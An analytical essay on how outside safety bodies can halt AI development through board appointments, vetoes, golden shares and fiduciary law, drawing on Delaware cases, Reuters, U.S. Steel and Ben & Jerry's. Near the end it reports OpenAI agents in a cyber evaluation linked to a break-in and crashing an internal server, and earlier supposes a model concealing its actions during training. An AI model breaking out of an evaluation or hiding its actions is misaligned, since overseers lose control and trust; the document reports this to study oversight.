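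A safety body that holds the only share in its class avoids this problem, because no other holder has to sign. But others can still dispute whether its trustees signed properly. The members of one family corporation replaced their board by written consent in May 2017, and the court confirmed the change only in August 2025 (Morris James' *Chancery Holds that Member Written Consent Successfully Removed Nonstock Corporation's Board*). The ruling invalidated later decisions by a board that was not validly in office, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in § 225 Action* (2025). A chief executive who wanted to keep training could cite such a dispute as a reason to continue until the court ruled.

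### Why appointing is not commanding

Directors appointed by a safety body owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, not to the safety body, under Laster's April 2026 decision in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*. *Fiduciary Duties* (Jenkins, 2026) reports Laster's view that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they instead serve the investors who appointed them. Laster defined the stockholders' interest as that of the "undifferentiated equity", ignoring the special rights of any class. A safety body's share may have no economic stake, so its appointees owe their duties largely to people who could lose money in a halt. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the public benefit, which gives them more room to support a halt.

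If a trust tells the directors it appointed to stop a training run, they may ask for the evidence and vote for the halt if they find it convincing, but they may not vote for it simply because the trust told them to. The Court of Chancery made a similar distinction for advisers in an October 2026 case about a company's duty to keep an accurate stock ledger, as Delaware Litigation reports. A board can rely on an adviser's work, but it can't hand over a core function and agree to be bound by the result.

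An appointee may therefore vote against the wishes of whoever chose her, as the Delaware Business Court Insider's *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* (2011) warned investors. The safety body can then remove her without giving a reason. It can't dictate a vote, but given time, it can keep replacing directors until four independently favour a halt.

### The case for and against indirect power

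Supporters of this arrangement can argue that directors have more relevant expertise than trustees. Trustees who meet a few times a year would struggle to judge whether a model is concealing its actions, whereas directors can question the engineers, read the incident reports and weigh a halt against the company's other obligations. Because officers already take instructions from the board, a halt it orders also has more legitimacy inside the company than one ordered by outsiders, and the chief executive is more likely to obey it.

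The strongest objection to appointment rights when a training run is already under way is that they take too long to use. They are better suited to decisions made over a longer period, such as who should lead the company or whether it should build a certain kind of system at all. A safety body can reduce the delay by choosing directors who already have firm views on when to halt, provided they consider each case with an open mind.

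It is harder to prevent a director's views from drifting after she is appointed. A director chosen for her caution may spend years hearing mostly from managers who want to release models. The board normally sets its own members' pay, and if it pays them in shares, they too lose money in a halt. The safety body might not notice that her views have changed until it needs her vote.

At Allied Artists, drift would have been hard to tell from capture, in which the people being supervised gain influence over their supervisors. Common stockholders elected four directors, but management had nominated all four. Two held salaried jobs at the studio and the other two were its lawyers, so all of the common stockholders' formal representatives depended on the company for income. A safety body that lets management propose its candidates could end up with the same kind of board.

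### Companies owned by foundations

Danish companies provide the best evidence on whether control can last when the people exercising it have no personal economic stake. Industrial foundations, nonprofits that own businesses, control some of Denmark's largest firms, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A foundation's main purpose under its charter is typically to own the company, and the foundation has no owners who can demand dividends or heirs who can sell.

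*Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundations were much more stable owners, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Foundation control does not seem to make a company uncompetitive. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) examined the accounts of Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than the rest.

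These results deserve some caution. Founders choose whether to hand their company to a foundation, and those who do may have built unusually durable businesses. Nine industrial foundations with an interest in the findings, including Novo Nordisk's, also helped to fund the project, as Thomsen and his co-authors disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019). The Carlsberg Foundation gave Thomsen a further grant of about 1 million kroner in 2020, according to its page on *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020). The literature is small and mostly concerns accounting performance, as Block (2020) observes.

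The larger difficulty with using an industrial foundation as a safety body is that it exists to preserve its company. Halting a release may mean harming the company to protect people outside it, and the Danish findings on survival and debt don't show whether a foundation would do this. The low turnover of managers could even be evidence against the model, because a safety body's main power is to replace people. Foundation owners may rarely need to use that power, or they may be reluctant to.

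Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, measured how separate each foundation's board was from the managers of its company. Companies performed better when the two were more separate. They propose that this is because separation makes a foundation's board see decisions roughly as an outside owner would. If safety judgments work the same way, then to guard against capture, trustees should not also be directors or executives of the developer, though this would make them more dependent on others for information.

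## Protective provisions, golden shares and other vetoes

A safety body with a veto can block a decision itself, while one that only appoints directors needs them to agree. If a developer's charter requires a trust's consent to release a model, the trust can stop the release by withholding consent, even if the directors want to go ahead. As a shareholder, the trust also has more freedom than the directors, because Delaware law generally lets shareholders vote as they please, although a controlling shareholder has some duties to the others.

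Investors have held vetoes for decades, usually to protect their money. A few governments and nonprofits have held them for other purposes, and their experience is the closest evidence of how well a safety veto might work.

### What investors can veto

Many start-up financings begin from the *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's US trade body. Such charters contain protective provisions, which let preferred stockholders as a group veto certain company actions by refusing consent. *Protective Provisions* (Rutan, 2026) lists the actions a standard set covers: selling or dissolving the company, changing the charter or bylaws, issuing shares that rank ahead of the investors' own, taking on large debts, paying dividends, and enlarging the pool of stock for employees. The company typically needs consent from holders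 of a majority of the preferred stock, or of 60% to 66% of it.

First-round investors tend to get a short list of vetoes. The list grows as the company raises more money, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, and later series of preferred stock may get vetoes of their own.

Every item on the standard list protects the value of an investment or its place in the order of payment, and none covers training, testing or releasing a model. But a developer that borrows to pay for computing may need the investors' consent to the loan, so they could delay a future training run by refusing it. The NVCA's template documents also offer an optional list of decisions, such as licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business, that need the approval of investor-appointed directors. Selling access to a model is ordinary business for a developer, but publishing the model's weights,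 the numbers that determine its behaviour, might not be. Investors negotiate these rights for financial reasons and may not want to use them for safety.

Postponing a release is not on the standard list of protective provisions either, so preferred stockholders normally cannot veto a board's decision to halt. An investor with enough bargaining power could ask for a veto, for example by requiring consent before the company withdraws a major product.

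Courts read these lists narrowly. Business Law Today warns lawyers that a company must state the special rights of preferred stock clearly, and that judges will not presume them. The NVCA's charter deliberately leaves out a general promise not to impair the investors' rights, using specific provisions instead of a "vague catchall". In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), investors had a veto over charter changes that harmed their stock. The company made such changes by merging with its own subsidiary, and the Court of Chancery refused to stop the merger because the veto didn't mention mergers.

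A safety body with a veto over "dangerous" releases faces the same problem, because the company could deny that a release was dangerous. The company would have less to dispute if the veto covered giving outsiders access to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing. The clause would also have to cover mergers, transfers to subsidiaries and other ways of reaching the same result.

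### Blocking an act and stopping a process

A veto preserves the existing state of affairs, so it can block a release but can't end a training run already under way unless the company needs consent to continue. Suppose a charter requires a safety body's consent to start any training run above a certain size. The body consents to a run in March, and in May evaluators find that the model has begun to conceal its actions. The body can refuse consent for the next run, and it can block the model's release if it has a separate veto over releases. But it can't stop the current run or any internal deployment that began before it had a say.

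Lawyers can partly solve this by making consent expire. If each consent lasts 30 days, a 100-day run needs the original consent and three renewals, and the company must stop if the body doesn't renew. Continuing a run then needs permission, much as it would with the safety cases that OpenAI proposed for long reinforcement learning runs. The body may still have to wait up to 30 days after a danger appears, or 15 on average if dangers are equally likely on any day. A shorter period cuts the wait but creates more work, and a body that is slow to meet would halt safe runs by accident. The body would need its own staff and a way to make decisions between meetings.

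A safety body that can veto releases can also influence training indirectly. During a training run, it could tell the company that it will not approve the model if the run continues. The company would then be spending money on a product it could not sell. This threat is weaker if the company mainly wants the model for its own research.

A veto holder's consent to give a model to 50 testers may not cover giving it to the public, and a careful clause would require fresh consent for each large expansion of access. But if the company publishes the model's weights, other people can copy them, and refusing consent later won't undo the release.

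### Charter or contract

A company can grant a veto in its charter or in a contract with the holder, and the legal consequences differ even when the wording is identical.

| | Veto in the charter | Veto in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The board and the shareholders, with a separate vote of the class whose rights would suffer | The parties who signed it |
| What happens to an act in breach | The act is void from the start | The act usually stands unless a court orders otherwise, and the holder can sue |
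| Who can normally enforce it | Holders of the share class | The parties, and anyone else to whom the contract gives that right |

Many founders hold contractual vetoes as well as extra votes. Shobe and Shobe examined companies that listed with two classes of stock between 2000 and 2021, and found that more than a quarter gave insiders significant control rights by contract on top of their high-vote shares. These contracts can give insiders a say in board decisions, most of which never go to a shareholder vote. When Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, he had 96.8% of the votes and a separate agreement that required his approval for major board decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026).

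A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 challenged the agreement in March 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster held the approval requirements invalid under section 141(a) because they took decisions away from the board. He also struck down terms on board size, filling vacancies and recommending Moelis's candidates to shareholders, but let Moelis keep the right to nominate candidates.

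Laster objected mainly to the document the company had used. He explained that Moelis could have obtained most of the same rights through the charter, and that the board could have issued him a single golden share, which carries a veto over listed decisions but little or no economic stake. A safety body that obtained its rights this way would have been secure even at the height of the dispute.

Other investors were less secure. The ruling cast doubt on thousands of stockholder agreements, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. The NVCA revised its model forms and now advises investors who insist on particular board committees to write that requirement into the charter. A safety body that depends on a committee has the same reason to write the committee into the charter.

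Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the state's company law, effective August 2024. A corporation may now promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take specified actions, or that it will first obtain the consent of named people or bodies, who don't have to own shares. A developer could therefore promise its largest investor that it will not release a model without the approval of an outside safety evaluator. The contract can't include terms that would be unlawful in a charter, and directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they sign it or decide whether to comply. The evaluator would need an express right to enforce the promise, because the investor might not want to sue and could agree with the company to cancel the promise.

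On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment in the Moelis case. It ruled that the pension fund had sued too late, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The court did not decide whether the approval requirements had been valid in 2014. It also did not interpret the new statute, which exempts lawsuits that were already pending when it took effect.

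The ruling depended on the distinction between void and voidable acts. A void act has no legal effect, however late the challenge, while a voidable act stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Bloomberg Law's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026) reports that the court found the terms "not void, but voidable", so Moelis kept his vetoes. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law that the court seemed to be signalling a "new day", in which controlling shareholders might get more leeway.

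Contractual vetoes are thus more legally secure than they were in early 2024. The charter is still the better place for a safety veto, because company actions that violate it have no legal effect. However, a court that declares a model's release void can't undo what customers have already done with the model.

### The Founders Share at Thomson Reuters

Reuters, the news agency, created one of the best-known golden shares when it listed on the stock market in 1984. A separate company, whose directors act as trustees, holds a single Founders Share to protect the Trust Principles, which commit the agency to independence, integrity and freedom from bias. The trustees do not normally run the business, but if someone acquires a stake large enough to threaten the principles, the trustees can outvote that shareholder.

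The Reuters trustees faced their hardest decision in 2007, when Thomson, a Canadian information company, proposed to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined business, but Reuters limited any single holder to 15%. The trustees waived the limit. Pehr Gyllenhammar, their chairman, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to continue. Woodbridge promised to support the principles, and the combined company, Thomson Reuters, issued a Founders Share of its own.

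The trustees had a clear trigger and ample power to block the takeover, but they allowed it because they judged that the company needed it. OpenAI made a similar argument for removing its profit caps in 2025, and a safety body would hear it whenever a halt threatened a developer's finances. The trustees' waiver may have been right, since Thomson Reuters survived with its principles and golden share in place, but it shows that a guardian can voluntarily give up a central protection.

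The share's value as a deterrent is hard to judge, because any hostile bidder it discouraged would have left no trace. It lets the trustees stop a takeover but gives them no control over what the agency publishes. A safety body with a similar share could keep a reckless buyer from taking over a developer and still have no say in the current management's next release.

One useful feature of the Founders Share is that a nomination committee with members from outside the company vets the new trustees who hold it, so neither the managers nor the controlling family can simply choose their own supervisors.

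### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it for about $14 billion. Nippon agreed to invest nearly $11 billion by 2028 and not to close, idle or sell the Granite City Works plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, according to S&P Global.

The government reportedly used its power within three months. In early September, U.S. Steel told Granite City's 800 workers that operations would end in November but that they would still be paid (Fortune, 2025). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan, he called the company's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said President Trump would invoke the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CBT News' *Trump invokes golden share, blocks US Steel Granite City plant closure*. On September 19, the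 company reversed its decision and promised to supply the plant with raw steel slabs "indefinitely".

The White House confirmed three days later that it had intervened, according to AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). In a statement quoted in AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025), U.S. Steel said only that it had wanted to "maintain flexibility". The dispute never reached a court.

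The terms probably helped because they were precise, naming the plant and giving a date. A promise to "support American steelmaking" would have been much easier to evade. The company might have argued that a plant with paid workers was not closed, but the workers' union said that the plan broke the agreement, and the terms left little room for a long debate.

Who held the share probably mattered at least as much. A company that defies the president risks trouble over tariffs, permits and government contracts, none of which depends on the golden share. A company might respond very differently if a charitable trust called to object to a model release. The Granite City case is therefore good evidence that a specific veto can work quickly, but weak evidence that it would work for a private safety body.

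The government's veto under the golden share also kept a U.S. Steel plant running when the company wanted to stop work there. A safety body usually wants the power to stop work, so a developer that copied these terms could make a halt harder. A government that feared losing an AI race could demand a share with a veto over pausing training or shutting down a data centre.

The holder of this share also changes with elections. A president may use its veto for reasons that have little to do with its original purpose, and a successor may decline to use it. A government has the money and authority to enforce the veto, but a developer's safety policy would then depend on whoever holds office.

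### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker, negotiated unusually ambitious contractual protections when Unilever bought it in 2000. Conopco, a Unilever subsidiary, became its sole shareholder. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, later filed the agreement in court with the *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

The agreement created an 11-member board. Seven independent directors, known as Class I, would choose their own successors. Two more came from a company named Meadowbrook Lane, Unilever appointed one, and the chief executive held the last seat. Conopco promised to elect each group's candidates and not to remove independent directors unless a majority of their class requested it in writing.

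The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could prevent the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found the act inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Conopco kept primary responsibility for finance and operations. It made the final decision on the annual business plan, and appointed and dismissed the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

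These arrangements lasted for about 20 years without a public rupture. According to the plaintiffs' account in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the independent directors prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. A veto suited most of these decisions because the directors wanted to keep something as it was.

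Serious conflict between Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever began in 2021, over the board's vote to end existing sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. According to the plaintiffs, Unilever supported the decision at first. In 2022 it sold the trademark rights for that market without the board's consent, which allowed the sales to continue under another owner. The directors sued. *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) relied on the board's primary responsibility for the brand. The two sides settled that December, and Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to make payments to human rights groups and a supplier of Palestinian farm products.

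The next dispute was about speech. The plaintiffs allege that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, and that it blocked three more statements on Gaza over the next six months. They also allege that it blocked a post in January 2025 because the post mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denies that it censored the company. Either way, the board's listed veto was of little use, because it let the directors stop the chief executive from approving an advertisement but did not clearly let them publish one. They had to rely on the broader phrase "primary responsibility", which Unilever could also cite from its own list of powers.

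### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024. By their account, a Unilever executive had already told Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to dismiss him if he didn't. In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. The board had a right to be consulted on the decision but could not veto it, so Unilever could remove the board's only ally in management.

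In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum. Magnum soon adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. By late January 2026, six of the eight sitting directors were gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The plaintiffs also say that Magnum changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent director.

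Magnum says it amended the bylaws lawfully. The plaintiffs answer that disqualifying directors is the same as removing them, which the agreement forbids unless a majority of their class requests it. They also say that most of the directors who lost their seats had served less than nine years. Both positions are possible because the agreement restricted removal without expressly ruling out new qualifications. It did bar certain "ineligible" directors and require board members to follow Unilever's code of conduct, which gave Magnum some basis for adding qualifications.

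The independent directors were in a weak position because they owned no shares. Unilever's subsidiary Conopco held all the stock, and a subsidiary of Magnum held it after the spin-off. The directors could only ask a court to make the shareholder keep its promise. Magnum would have found it harder to change the rules alone if a trust had held a separate class of stock with the right to elect the independent directors, and the charter had protected that right.

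### Who could take the promise to court

The 2000 agreement between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's gave two members of the Ben & Jerry's board the power to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement, according to Food Online (2000). Having Unilever cover the costs was sensible, because an oversight body that has to pay its own lawyers may give up before a multinational does. But the agreement did not settle whether the other directors could sue.

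Much of the later case depended on whether Ben & Jerry's independent board could sue in the company's name. The company had signed the merger agreement, but the board had not. The directors argued that they could sue for the company because otherwise only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could do so, and Unilever would have to sue itself. This was a strong practical argument, but Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, rejected it in August 2026. The judge held that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave the Class I directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports.

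Castel dismissed large parts of the complaint, including the censorship claims. In September, however, Magnum was still contesting allegations that it had wrongfully removed directors and failed to honour the 2022 settlement, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. The former chair, Anuradha Mittal, had also sued for defamation in California. *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on October 28 the judge there said he was unlikely to dismiss her claims against Unilever and was inclined to move the case to New York.

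The parent companies also had influence through funding. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the brand supports, had received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. The plaintiffs say Unilever withheld most of the funding for 2024 during an audit, and that Magnum later attached conditions to future payments, including term limits for the foundation's trustees. In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the directors' lawsuit, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). A safety body that receives its budget each year from the developer could face the same choice between keeping its funding and pursuing its claims in court.

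In its case against the old board, Magnum filed counterclaims on September 4 accusing Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties, appointing friends as directors and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the claims an attempt to intimidate her. No court has settled these allegations, but they concern a real weakness of the 2000 agreement. Directors who choose their own successors have nobody above them to correct a poor choice, and the owner may then see changing the rules as its only remedy. Ben & Jerry's also denies that it has abandoned its mission. A spokesperson told Food Processing that the brand had recently criticised the Trump administration's position on postal voting (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026).

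Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They find only one earlier example of guardians who can override investors like this, the Ben & Jerry's board, and conclude that the experiment failed. Danish industrial foundations also choose their own boards and control companies with outside investors, so Ben & Jerry's is the sole precedent only if a foundation that preserves a business counts as a different kind of guardian.

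It is fair to say that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement failed in the end, but the board did influence products and sourcing for two decades before its quarrel with Unilever. The problem that did the most damage was that its directors had to prove they could speak for the company before they could defend their rights in court. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are in a different position because both own shares and can sue as shareholders to defend the rights those shares carry. The Foundation has approval rights over some decisions as well as the right to appoint directors.

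## What directors may lawfully do when safety costs money

A safety body that appoints directors or holds a veto still needs a board that can lawfully accept the cost of a halt. Suppose a developer's evaluators find that users can prompt a finished model to attack computer networks. The board delays the release for three months while engineers fix the problem, and the company loses $5 billion in revenue. If a shareholder sues, the outcome will depend on the kind of company and the reasons the directors gave.

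### An ordinary corporation

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe two fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company, not for themselves or anyone else. A director who voted to delay a model because she owned shares in a rival developer would breach this duty.

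Courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. A shareholder who can't rebut the presumption can win only if the decision had no rational business purpose. The judge doesn't ask whether a delay for safety was wise. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a plaintiff who wants money from them generally has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

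The rule can protect a board that gives up revenue partly for its neighbours' sake. Philip Wrigley, who controlled baseball's Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights for night games, in part because he thought they would harm the surrounding area. A minority shareholder sued, pointing out that almost every other team played at night. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court dismissed the case. The judges themselves suggested a business reason for the refusal, that a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team.

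*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is less encouraging for a cautious board. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that published most classified advertisements for free, and eBay owned 28.4% of its stock. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men diluted its stake and adopted a plan that made it harder for eBay to sell its shares as a block. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service. Chancellor Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down both measures. He held that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the stockholders' benefit and can't defend a policy that openly aims not to do so. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) likewise describes directors' traditional duty as maximising stockholder value.

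The two cases can be reconciled. Newmark and Buckmaster had taken defensive measures against another stockholder, which Delaware courts require directors to justify. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, which would have overruled an everyday business decision. Delaying a release is much closer to Wrigley's refusal to install lights than to those defensive measures. The danger for directors is announcing that they have sacrificed the stockholders' interests for someone else's.

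They can usually avoid saying so, because a delay often makes financial sense. It does if:

reduction in the chance of a disaster × cost of the disaster to the company > cost of the delay

OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. If a disastrous release would destroy a fifth of that value, or $250 billion, then a delay that costs $5 billion in revenue breaks even when it lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points. The threshold is probably lower, since only part of the lost revenue would have been profit and some customers will buy later.

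This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. If the model would mostly hurt strangers who could never recover damages, the directors might conclude that the delay costs stockholders more than it saves them. If they delayed anyway, they would probably win in court, but their lawyers would urge them to find a business reason and put it in the minutes.

Directors have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. In his view, Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A reckless buyer could put the same pressure on a cautious AI developer.

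### A public benefit corporation

Directors of a PBC can openly consider the harm to strangers, because they must balance it against the stockholders' interests and the company's stated public benefit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This protects an informed, disinterested decision if a sensible person could have agreed with it, a test the three-month delay easily meets.

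Under the same section, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether to award damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder who proved that the board had balanced badly might therefore win a court order but no money from the directors.

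Few shareholders can bring such a case. Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. At OpenAI's November valuation, that is about $25 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, however, plaintiffs need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported for Anthropic, a listing would cut the threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. Investors with that much stock could then sue whether they thought the board too cautious or reckless. The threshold applies only to claims about balancing, so a shareholder with a smaller stake could still sue over self-dealing.

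The public has no right to sue under these sections. Directors of a PBC owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they would gain from its public benefit. If a company's model attacked a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the company for the damage under other laws, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance its interests.

These rules have not been tested at a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI. The listed public benefit corporations that Boston 25 News names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller.

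### Permission to halt and the obligation to halt

The law protects a PBC's directors just as well if they release the model to earn the $5 billion. They need only read the evaluators' report, consider the people at risk and reach a conclusion that a sensible person could share. The board decides how to weigh the competing interests, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out. PBC status therefore helps directors who already want to halt but puts little pressure on other directors to do so.

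Other rules come closer to requiring a halt, and they apply to ordinary corporations too. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, as the Court of Chancery explained in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people. If a release would be illegal, the duty of loyalty requires directors to stop it, however profitable it would be.

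A developer's own promises can create such a legal limit. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, if it breaks its published Frontier Governance Framework. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can reduce their legal exposure by promising less. The group considers the Frontier Governance Framework weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which includes a commitment to stop further development of models with certain critical capabilities.

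Directors must also make a good-faith effort to learn about the main dangers in their business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. A developer's board that received no regular reports on dangerous models might face a similar claim. This duty would help the evaluators' finding reach the directors, but it would not require any particular response.

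### OpenAI's mission-only clause

In May 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating its restructuring, Not For Private Gain warned that the new PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless the charter gave them one. The charter OpenAI filed that October gives them that duty for one category of decisions, those about safety and security. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the charter requires the board "to consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

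The clause restricts the reasons for a decision more than the decision itself. The table shows how three possible reasons would fare at each kind of company.

| The board's reason | Ordinary corporation | PBC | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, because an incident would cost stockholders more than $5 billion | Lawful | Lawful, if the board also considers other interests | Not allowed |
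| Delay, because outsiders could be hurt, although stockholders will lose money | Risky to admit | Lawful | Lawful, if the delay serves the mission |
| Release, because stockholders want the $5 billion | Lawful, if the release is legal | Lawful, if the board also weighs the danger | Not allowed |

A stockholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the delay would have a weak case, because the charter forbade them to consider his loss. He might argue that the clause conflicts with the balancing duty in section 365. OpenAI could answer that section 141(a) lets a charter change how a board manages the company, and that the directors still balance all three interests in their other decisions. Delaware's courts do not seem to have settled the question.

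Even under this clause, directors can approve a release if they honestly believe it serves the mission. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have argued that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who shares that view could treat a quick release as a safety measure. Another could argue that the mission needs the $5 billion, much as OpenAI argued when it gave up its profit caps. The clause bars directors from considering the stockholders' money, but it doesn't clearly bar them from considering money as a means to the mission, and this is probably its largest loophole.

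The phrase "safety and security" is also undefined. It must cover delaying a model because it failed a safety test, and the memorandum expressly includes all decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee. Other cases are less certain, such as the safety team's budget or the start date of a training run. If the directors classify a decision as commercial, they can go back to balancing. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. In 2025, the group had regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission might also conflict.

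The clause applies to directors, but employees make many of the important decisions. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause because of this and other incidents. Outsiders can't easily confirm that rating because they don't know whether any director considered these decisions, let alone for what reasons.

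### Who can enforce a mission

The OpenAI Foundation is best placed to enforce the clause. It can replace the PBC's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and it could sue as a stockholder. No one can change the part of the charter that contains the clause without the Foundation's written approval. Other investors could sue to enforce the charter, but few would want to defend a rule that disregards their financial interests.

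Unlike the PBC's directors, the Foundation's directors owe loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. They must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" in every decision. They may consider the value of the nonprofit's investments, but only because the money can pay for charitable work. In the example, they would have to support the delay if the release would harm the mission, even though the delay had reduced the Foundation's wealth.

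Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. On the PBC's board, they must consider stockholders' profits in most decisions but ignore those profits on safety questions, and when they meet as the Foundation's board, they must serve only the mission. They are unlikely to sue themselves for failing to enforce the clause.

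State attorneys general can step in because a charity has no owners to protect its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Either can investigate and ask a court to make a nonprofit's directors follow its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

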